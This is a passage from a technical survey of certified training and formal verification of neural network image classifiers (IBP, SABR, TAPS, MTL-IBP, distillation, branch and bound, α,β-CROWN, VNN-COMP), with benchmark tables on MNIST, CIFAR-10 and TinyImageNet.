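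An exact solver doesn't have this problem, but it certifies few additional images on most of these networks. For Gowal and colleagues' IBP network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, boxes certified 91.79% of the images and the solver 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04%. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver certified almost six percentage points more.

### Abstract layers

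Researchers next tried to train larger networks. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, first posted in 2019, Mirman and colleagues put the earlier limit for certified training at about 230,000 neurons. They aimed to train ResNet-34, a 34-layer network from a family designed for full-sized photographs, although they used the small images of CIFAR-10.

Abstract layers are based on an idea from program verification, where engineers add annotations that help a verifier but don't affect how the program runs. An abstract layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged and acts only on the hybrid zonotope that passes through the analyser. A correlation layer, for example, replaces the private error terms of selected neurons with shared ones. This doesn't change the zonotope's current shape, but it lets the following layers track how values depend on each other.

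For example, suppose a neuron's value is x = β, where β is a private error term that can be anywhere in [−1, 1]. The next layer computes x and −x, and the one after adds them. Because β is private, the analyser treats the errors in x and −x as independent, so it bounds their sum between −2 and 2. A correlation layer placed before these two layers replaces β with a shared term e₁. The two values are then e₁ and −e₁, and their sum is exactly 0. A decorrelation layer converts shared terms back into private ones, which loses these relations but makes the rest of the analysis faster. The designer decides where precision is worth the extra analysis time, for instance by correlating only the 32 inputs with the largest upper bounds.

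In very deep networks, the error in the bounds can also grow exponentially from layer to layer until the numbers overflow, which makes the loss at the output useless. Mirman and colleagues added a second loss at an intermediate layer, before the bounds become too large, that penalises overlap between the ranges of different neurons.

Abstract layers helped modestly. On a residual network with 312,000 neurons, a few well-placed abstract layers raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 17.7% to 19.6%, but increased the time per pass through the training images from 130 to 220 seconds. Across five training schemes, the change in certified accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +1.9 percentage points. On SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network, abstract layers lowered certified accuracy from 20.5% to 18.5%.

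The training scheme mattered more for SkipNet-18. With the IBP schedule, the network reached only 10.2% standard accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten classes. It trained successfully when Mirman and colleagues centred the boxes on random points near each image rather than on the image itself.

### A record in size

The two largest networks in the paper were ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100. DenseNet-100 has 99 layers, with many connections that skip ahead. Neither network used abstract layers, except for the correlation layer that all the networks had before the final scores. The table compares them with smaller networks that Mirman and colleagues trained on the same images for the same radius, 8/255.

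| Network | Neurons | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 500 | 33.5% | 19.0% |
| Small convolutional | 4,852 | 42.6% | 24.9% |
| Large convolutional | 229,576 | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Small residual | 311,796 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 36.4% | 21.9% |

DenseNet-100 had about 20 times as many neurons as the earlier limit, but it had fewer certified images than a convolutional network with under 5,000 neurons. ResNet-34 was barely ahead of a fully connected network with 500 neurons. The comparison shows no gain in robustness from the largest networks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size because the training schemes and verification domains differed.

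Their skip connections may explain why they could be trained at all. Mirman and colleagues suggest that such a network can first learn to send its signals through the skip connections, which makes it act like a small network that can be verified, and then use the remaining layers where they don't prevent verification. A network with 640,000 neurons and no skip connections was much harder to train. It needed abstract layers and two intermediate losses, and reached a certified accuracy of 3.0%.

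A network in the paper by Gowal and colleagues also exceeds the limit of 230,000 neurons, with 1.8 million hidden units. They trained it with IBP on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a radius of 1/255. Its standard accuracy was 16.0%, while ordinary training reached 51.2%. Boxes certified 6.1% of the images, compared with 0.1% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

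## Why looser bounds trained better, and the cost in accuracy

Boxes are the loosest bounds in common use, yet many of the best certified networks of 2018 and 2019 were trained with them. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same small MNIST network with five kinds of bounds, then certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 with the bounds it had trained on. To rank the bounds by tightness, they applied all five to one ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of images certified at each radius and took the area under each curve.

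| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is a hybrid zonotope that treats unstable ReLUs as boxes do but keeps exact linear relations everywhere else. CROWN-IBP here keeps its tighter bound to the end of training instead of switching to intervals. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, boxes certified 29.0% of images and the next best, CROWN-IBP, 24.3%. Boxes lost only once in six comparisons, to CROWN-IBP on a fully connected network for pictures of clothing, by 40.4% to 41.1%.

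All these tests used large radii. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues had kept CROWN-IBP's tighter bound throughout training, and Kaulen and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that this works. After careful tuning, CROWN-IBP certified 60.94% of images at this radius, compared with 55.99% for IBP, and its standard accuracy was about seven points higher. At 8/255, the best settings reduced the tighter bound's weight almost to zero. The advantage of boxes therefore seems to depend on a large radius.

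### Why gradient descent does worse with tighter bounds

hBox is always at least as tight as boxes, so it can certify every image that boxes can. On the best network that box training could possibly find, hBox would do at least as well. With a perfect optimiser, then, training with hBox could never give a worse result. Since it did, gradient descent must have ended at worse weights, and Jovanović and colleagues proposed two reasons.

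One reason is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and an adjustable constant w. If w is just below zero, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line for the ReLU, and the neuron's lower bound is 1. If w is just above zero, CROWN uses the line x + w, whose minimum is w − 1, so the neuron's lower bound is w. A tiny change in w therefore drops the bound from 1 to almost 0, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect this drop. hBox bounds also jump, at the points where a ReLU becomes stable. The bounds from boxes and DeepZ never jump.

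The other reason is what Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. They shifted the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and examined how complicated the final bound is as a function of δ. For boxes, the bound is piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l) for each unstable ReLU, and both u and l depend on δ, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can multiply from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, the formula allows a degree of up to 60,000 in the worst case. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

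Of the five, only boxes have neither problem, which fits the results. But five cases are few, and an experiment with deliberately loosened boxes is more informative. Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by a fixed margin before each ReLU. In a second version, the margin followed a sawtooth between zero and that same value, which made the bounds tighter but gave them jumps. At a margin of 1, the fixed version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. The sawtooth version certified 81.8% when its jumps were far apart and 57.0% when they were 1,000 times as frequent, so tighter bounds helped as long as there were few jumps. The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the jumps, because making them more frequent also makes the slopes between them steeper.

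Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter relaxations by modifying them, but changes that removed jumps often loosened the bounds or introduced jumps elsewhere. None of the modified versions worked better than boxes for training.

### What box training does to the weights

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied networks produced by box training. Their main measure, propagation tightness, is the width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact.

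Suppose a pixel influences an output along two paths through linear layers, one with a total weight of 3 and the other with −2. Raising the pixel by ε raises the output by 3ε − 2ε = ε. IBP ignores the signs and allows a change of 5ε, so the tightness is 1/5. In a linear network with random weights and one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the average tightness is about 0.056. This average falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth.

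IBP is exact only if all the paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign. In a two-layer linear network without zero weights, this means that any two outputs must respond to every input in the same direction, or to every input in opposite directions. In a classifier with three classes, at least two of the scores would then move in the same direction whenever any one pixel changed. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs relating inputs to outputs can be chosen freely.

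Real networks have ReLUs, so Mao and colleagues measured tightness in a tiny neighbourhood of each image, where each ReLU stays either active or inactive. On a small CIFAR-10 network, box training at large radii raised tightness to 0.98, while adversarial training hardly changed it. Box analysis is almost exact for the box-trained network, but the network's weights are heavily constrained, which helps to explain its low standard accuracy.

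Narrow layers cause a further loss of precision. Points that lie in k dimensions can pass through a layer of k neurons unchanged, but the boxes around them get wider. If a linear layer compresses a very large input to 100 random directions and the next layer expands it again, IBP's output box is about 64 times as wide as the input box. Even the smallest box that contains all the outputs is about eight times as wide. In experiments on CIFAR-10, more width kept improving the fit to the training images, while more depth helped only up to seven layers.

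Mao and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that ReLU networks certifiable with boxes can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that gradient descent can find them. Mao and colleagues also cite a 2022 result that boxes can't be fully precise for functions with points of non-invertibility, such as the turning point of |x|.

### SABR: a small box around an attack

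The next methods kept boxes but used them less. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR (small adversarial bounding regions). SABR first runs a PGD attack to find a point with a high loss. It then places a box of radius λε around that point, moving the centre if necessary so that the small box stays inside the original one, and computes the IBP loss there:

L_SABR = L_IBP(x′, λε),

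where x′ is the new centre. With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training. For one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Müller and colleagues set λ to 0.05.

For the network f(x) = w₁ReLU(x) + w₂ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], IBP's upper bound was w₁ + w₂, so training had to lower both weights from 1 to 0.75 to prove that f(x) is at most 1.5. If SABR uses λ = 0.1 and the attack ends at x = 1, the small box is [0.8, 1]. The second ReLU outputs zero throughout this box, so the upper bound is w₁. Training can therefore leave both weights at 1, and the network still computes |x|.

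However, the SABR loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low loss does not prove that a network is robust. A separate verifier has to prove this after training, and boxes are too weak to do it. As λ fell, the share of images that boxes could certify dropped quickly. DeepPoly lost precision more slowly, but it did not certify more images even though the networks were more accurate. Only a branch-and-bound verifier certified more images as λ fell, until λ became too small. SABR therefore depended on improvements in verification since 2018.

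SABR networks are still much easier to verify than adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with box bounds, 1.2% of the ReLUs were unstable after IBP training, 3.7% after SABR and 65.5% after adversarial training. Mao and colleagues compared these methods and COLT on a smaller, four-layer network. COLT, a method from 2020, attacks the network inside zonotopes rather than boxes.

| Radius | Training | Tightness | Standard | Certified |
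|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| 2/255 | COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| 8/255 | COLT | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At the smaller radius, COLT certified the most images even though its network's tightness was under 0.01, so a network can certify well without weights that make box bounds tight. At 8/255, the two box-based methods certified more images than COLT, and SABR's tightness was almost as high as IBP's.

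### TAPS and MTL-IBP: other ways to mix attacks and boxes

SABR reduces the size of the box at the input. TAPS, which Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, proposed, instead stops using boxes partway through the network. IBP carries the full input box through the first layers, and a PGD attack then searches the resulting box for the point that does most harm in the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst case, the attack underestimates it, and the two errors partly cancel. If g stands for the remaining layers and z for a point in the intermediate box, the loss is

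L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ exp(max over z of [gᵢ(z) − g_y(z)])),

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes i. Each maximum comes from its own attack.

Both parts of the network have to train together, but the point where an attack ends has no well-defined gradient with respect to the sides of the box, so TAPS uses an artificial one. If the point lies on a side of the box, the full gradient passes to that side. The amount passed falls to zero as the point moves towards the middle. COLT had no way to pass a gradient between the parts, so it had to train the network in stages, which took almost two days for four layers.

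On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a network trained with the TAPS loss alone reached a standard accuracy of 98.5%, but the verifier certified only 17.5% of the images tried and took an average of 817 seconds on each. Mao and colleagues therefore multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss. Training with this product gave a certified accuracy of 93.62%, at seven seconds per image, while the IBP loss alone gave 93.15%. They also combined TAPS with SABR's small input box to make STAPS.

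MTL-IBP is simpler. It computes an adversarial loss and an IBP loss separately and takes a weighted average:

L_MTL-IBP = α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_adversarial.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) places it in a family of losses that move continuously from adversarial training to IBP as one parameter rises from 0 to 1. The family also includes SABR and CC-IBP, which averages the differences between scores instead of the losses.

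### What survived equal tuning

Each of these papers compared its own carefully tuned method with figures from earlier papers. *CTBENCH* (2024) put the methods into one code library and tuned each by grid search, with up to 250 trials. The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, and the radius used for it is 1/255. The published IBP figures come from a 2021 version with better starting weights and a shorter training schedule.

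| Method | Figures | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | published | 66.84%, 52.85% | 48.94%, 34.97% | 25.92%, 17.87% |
| IBP | CTBENCH | 67.49%, 55.99% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 26.77%, 19.82% |
| SABR | published | 79.24%, 62.84% | 52.38%, 35.13% | 28.85%, 20.46% |
| SABR | CTBENCH | 77.86%, 63.61% | 52.71%, 35.34% | 30.58%, 20.96% |
| TAPS | published | 75.09%, 61.56% | 49.76%, 35.10% | 28.34%, 20.82% |
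| TAPS or STAPS | CTBENCH | 77.05%, 64.21% | 49.96%, 35.25% | 30.63%, 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | published | 80.11%, 63.24% | 53.35%, 35.44% | 37.56%, 26.09% |
| MTL-IBP | CTBENCH | 78.82%, 64.41% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 35.97%, 27.73% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP in certified accuracy was 10.4 points, which fell to 8.4 after equal tuning. On TinyImageNet, the lead fell from 8.2 points to 7.9. At 8/255, the lead fell from half a point to 0.13. The newer methods still had an advantage in standard accuracy at that radius, with MTL-IBP almost six points ahead of IBP.

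Kaulen and colleagues object that a single pair of standard and certified accuracies per method still depends on which of the two the tuning favours. At 2/255, for instance, MTL-IBP gained certified accuracy in *CTBENCH* but lost standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR generally gave the best results when high standard accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP when high certified accuracy was. At 8/255, neither had displaced IBP and CROWN-IBP.

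Verification took much of the computing time in these comparisons. For the MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged.

### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which the outputs of a trained network, the teacher, guide the training of another, the student. Distillation usually transfers knowledge from a large network to a small one, but here both networks have the same architecture. The teacher has gone through adversarial training, so it is accurate and resists attacks but is hard to verify.

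In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student sees an attacked image and tries to reproduce the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the original:

L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on the attacked x) + α · L_IBP.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger lead for the correct class, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 16%, the best lead for cat over dog is ln(0.80/0.16), or about 1.6. Melis and colleagues used these pairs of teachers and students to compare adversarial and certified training.

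*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. This term compares the activations just before the last layer instead of the final probabilities. De Palma repeated each training run six times. At 2/255, distillation raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only standard accuracy improved clearly. Both accuracies also rose on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy rose from 13.56% to 14.12%, more than twice the 6.1% that Gowal and colleagues had reached in 2018.

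Melis and colleagues also ran CC-Dist in the *CTBENCH* library, where it certified 59.80% of images at 2/255, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. They acknowledge that this comparison favours AD-CERT, because both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. In De Palma's experiments, CC-Dist was within one percentage point of AD-CERT.

### The best figures so far

The table gives standard and certified accuracy for the strongest results. For Kaulen and colleagues, it lists the networks they picked from their fronts to compare with *CTBENCH*.

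| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |
| CC-Dist (average) | De Palma | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 43.86%, 27.61% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
| IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18%, 55.99% | 50.98%, 35.35% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
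| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72%, 56.94% | 54.84%, 40.39% | 25.69%, 18.18% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues describe their 28.19% as the best result, but the MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images scored more than two points higher.

At 8/255, SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, leads by a wide margin. Among ReLU networks, AD-CERT is half a point ahead of IBP, a method from 2018. De Palma's average at this radius has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus half a point, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant. On this evidence, eight years of work have hardly changed the certified accuracy of ReLU networks at 8/255.

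All the ReLU results in the table come from CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. It is based on the large network of Gowal and colleagues, which had about 230,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-34 that Mirman and colleagues trained in 2019 was about four times as large, and their DenseNet-100 about 20 times. Certified training has since improved on a smaller network, but researchers have not moved to larger ones.

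### Where the accuracy goes

At a radius of 2/255, IBP's loose bounds caused much of its loss in accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, replacing the IBP loss with MTL-IBP's raised standard accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by eight. Since both rose, robustness itself did not require IBP's lower standard accuracy. *CTBENCH* also found that networks with lower propagation tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy at a small radius, but the relation was unclear at larger radii.

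Training for robustness lowers standard accuracy even when it uses no bounds. The adversarially trained CNN7 networks of Melis and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 88.67% at 2/255 and 78.95% at 8/255. Adversarial training may not find the best robust network, so this ten-point drop doesn't establish how much accuracy a robust network must lose.

The teachers use the same CNN7 architecture as the certified networks but are more accurate, so CNN7 has the capacity for higher accuracy. De Palma's comparison shows how much accuracy the teachers gain by not having to be verifiable. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images.

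| Images and radius | Teacher, standard | Student, standard | Teacher, certified | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 81.55% | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 55.13% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 43.78% | 17.4% | 32.6% |

The student loses 23 points of standard accuracy at 8/255, but under seven in the other two cases. The TinyImageNet teacher is also more verifiable than the others. Melis and colleagues had found no proofs for theirs, but had tried only ten images.

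A network might still need more capacity to be both accurate and verifiable, but the evidence for this is weak. When Mao and colleagues doubled the width of CNN7, certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. They write that extra width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but their figure for IBP at 8/255 fell from 34.17% to 33.98%. These tests changed only the width and used box-based training, so they don't rule out larger gains from a different design.

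SortNet uses neurons that guarantee no score changes by more than the largest change to any pixel. An image is therefore safe whenever the correct class leads by more than 2ε, which can be checked without propagating boxes through the layers. At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is about five points higher than the best ReLU network's, and its standard accuracy is slightly higher too, so the difficulty of the task alone can't explain why ReLU networks have stalled near 35%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. At 2/255, however, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is eight points higher than SortNet's.

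## Branch and bound: exact verification after 2018

Work on complete verifiers continued after abstract interpretation and certified training arrived. SABR and its successors depend on a complete verifier to certify their networks. Researchers also built the fast bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly into complete verifiers, which work best on networks that training has made easy to verify.

### A whole-number variable for each ReLU

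In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) expressed verification as a mixed integer programming problem. Katz and colleagues had tried this with the solver Gurobi, but it solved only three of their eight aircraft queries. Tjeng and colleagues had much more success by giving the solver better bounds.

Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between a negative l and a positive u. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints on the output y:

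y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third constraint forces y to be 0, and if a = 1, the last one forces y to equal x. A stable ReLU doesn't need the variable a.

The solver begins by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For each ReLU, the constraints now describe exactly the triangle that Ehlers had used. If this relaxed problem proves the property, the solver stops. Otherwise it picks an a with a fractional value, such as 0.4, solves one problem with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and continues in the same way.

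Using separate bounds l and u can make verification much faster. Several earlier encodings replaced both with a single number M, the larger of −l and u. For an input between −1 and 9, M is 9, and at x = −1 the relaxed constraints then allow outputs up to 4. Separate bounds allow only the correct output, 0. When Tjeng and colleagues switched their verifier to the single number, its average time per MNIST image rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

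Their verifier first computes the bounds with interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for ReLUs that still appear unstable, since tighter bounds on a stable ReLU would change nothing. This halved the time needed to compute the bounds. It also computes the bounds for the box around the image under study. When the bounds instead covered all possible images, the average time was 58 seconds.

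### Closing the gap between attack and proof

Wong and Kolter had shown that the true robust accuracy of their MNIST network at ε = 0.1 was between 94.18% and 95.89%. Tjeng and colleagues found either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every test image, which put the figure at exactly 95.62%. They describe this as the first exact result of its kind for MNIST. The verification took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

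Attacks were much less reliable at larger radii. For a network trained in the same way at ε = 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 60.8% but true robust accuracy was 51.0%, so PGD had missed an adversarial example for almost one image in ten.

The largest network, with 107,496 units, was the residual network that Wong and colleagues had trained for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 22.40% and 22.71%. A complete verifier could handle this network in 2018 because few of its ReLUs were unstable on any one image. The table shows the same effect on MNIST networks at ε = 0.1.

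| Training and architecture | ReLUs | Unstable, average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Wong and Kolter, small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| adversarial, small convolutional | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 |
| adversarial, two hidden layers | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |

The network with 500 ReLUs took the longest to verify, almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. Time also depended on how many wrong labels the verifier could rule out from the bounds alone, and for the 500-ReLU network it could rule out none.

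Tjeng and colleagues report that their method was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex on small MNIST networks, although the Reluplex times came from another group's experiments. They also found that, under the ℓ∞ norm, the best lower bound incomplete verifiers could prove on the distance to the nearest adversarial example was less than half the true distance.

### Splitting until the bound is good enough

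In 2018 Rudy Bunel and colleagues pointed out that solvers as different as Reluplex and the integer programming methods follow a scheme known in optimisation as branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole input set. If that bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, splitting again wherever the bound is still too loose. The search ends when the verifier has proved every case or found a counterexample. The methods differ in how they compute bounds, what they split and which case they examine next.

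The function g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], shows how this gets past the convex relaxation barrier. Its true maximum is 2, but no analysis that relaxes each ReLU separately with a triangle can prove a bound below 3. Suppose the property to prove is that g is at most 2.5. Splitting on the ReLUs gives these bounds:

| Case | Upper bound on g | Result |
|---|---|---|
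| all inputs | 3 | split |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 | proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 3 | split |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 | proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 | proved |

A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 gives bounds of 4/3 for the left half and 8/3 for the right half. Cutting the right half at x₂ = 0 lowers its bound to 2.5 on both sides, which is just enough. Each split narrows the input range, so it can make many ReLUs stable at once. Tjeng and colleagues suggested adding input splitting to their method.

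Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu, which have five. Halving each input range once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a network that classifies MNIST images. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split ReLUs instead.

### β-CROWN: bounds that take account of the splits

A search may need to bound many thousands of cases, and solving a linear program for each one is slow. CROWN computes bounds much faster and runs well on graphics processors, but it doesn't use all the information a split provides. It can replace a ReLU with zero if the split makes it inactive. However, its final step still takes the worst input from the whole original box, including inputs the split has excluded.

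Suppose a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the network computes 2x₁ + x₂ on that side of the split. The maximum over the whole box is 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, but that point violates the condition. Shrinking the box doesn't help, because the smallest box containing the permitted half is still the full square.

β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

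2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂).

This holds because x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this case, so the last term can only raise the right side. The maximum of the right side over the box is 3 with β = 0 and 2 with β = 0.5. With β = 1, the right side is x₁, so its maximum is 1, which is the true maximum under the condition.

Each split gets its own multiplier. Any nonnegative multiplier gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the multipliers by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with the slopes. A GPU can bound many cases at once.

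The verifier built on this idea is called α,β-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its developers' description. The program now also uses cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of values, and can split on functions other than ReLUs. For small networks it can switch to the integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with bounds from α-CROWN. Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition, discards parts of a case that it has already ruled out. The developers report that it more than halved both the problem size and the running time on networks that help to prove a control system stable.

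### NeuralSAT: learning from contradictions

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, returns to the design of the SMT solvers. It guesses the modes of the unstable ReLUs but checks the guesses with an over-approximation of the network instead of simplex.

NeuralSAT differs from plain branch and bound mainly in using clause learning, as SAT solvers do. Suppose it has fixed the modes of eight ReLUs and finds a contradiction that depends on only two of them. It then rules out that pair of modes in the rest of the search. A verifier that only splits and bounds may reach the same contradiction again each time the other six ReLUs have different modes.

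NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning for individual problems, unlike many competitors. It finished second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026.

### Training for fewer unstable ReLUs

Unstable ReLUs cause most of the verifier's computation, so training a network to have fewer of them can make verification easier. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) tested this with the integer programming verifier in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They started from a small, adversarially trained MNIST network. With an hour per image, the verifier could prove robustness at ε = 0.1 for only 19 of the first 100 images.

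Simplifying the network already made verification much faster. Xiao and colleagues penalized the size of the weights during training and deleted all weights below 0.001. They also removed ReLUs that almost always stayed in one mode on the training images. The verifier then certified 91.58% of the test images with a limit of two minutes each, and the average solving time fell from 2,970 seconds to 6.4. Standard accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.94%. Tjeng and colleagues had certified 92.79% for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, perhaps because its weights were sparser too.

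To make more ReLUs stable, Xiao and colleagues added a term to the training loss for each ReLU:

−tanh(1 + l·u),

where l and u are interval bounds on its input and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The product l·u is negative only if the ReLU is unstable. For bounds of −1 and 2 the term is 0.76, and for bounds of 1 and 2 it is almost −1, so training favours the stable ReLU.

This sped up verification on MNIST by a further factor of 4 to 13 and reduced standard accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, the speed-up was only a factor of 1.6 to 3.7, and accuracy fell more. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without and with the added term.

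| Images and radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94%, 98.68% | 91.58%, 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40%, 98.10% | 86.45%, 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75%, 97.33% | 77.99%, 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64%, 61.12% | 45.53%, 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69%, 40.45% | 7.09%, 20.27% |

At 8/255, certified accuracy almost tripled, mainly because the verifier now finished within the time limit on far more images. Accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the network had not become more resistant to attack.

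A larger weight on the added term brought a larger gain. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times as fast, but lowered standard accuracy by a full percentage point. A month after Xiao and colleagues posted their paper, IBP used the same kind of interval bounds to train directly on the worst-case loss and certified 91.79% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3.

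Conversely, adding unstable ReLUs makes a network harder to verify. ReluSplitter is a program that does this without changing the function the network computes. The 2026 competition included 120 instances based on it, some of which used the original networks for comparison. The two best tools solved all 120, but PyRAT, which placed third overall, solved only 94.

### An annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented computers of equal cost. A benchmark is a set of related instances, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances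 the same weight as one with 1,080.

α,β-CROWN won the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025 by deciding 2,575 instances, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on branch and bound combined with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN had come to this design from machine learning, NeuralSAT from SMT solving, and PyRAT, a French tool that uses zonotopes, from abstract interpretation.

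The regular track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. The previous year's had 16 benchmarks, so the totals for the two years aren't comparable. The table shows the four best tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that finished ninth of 13.

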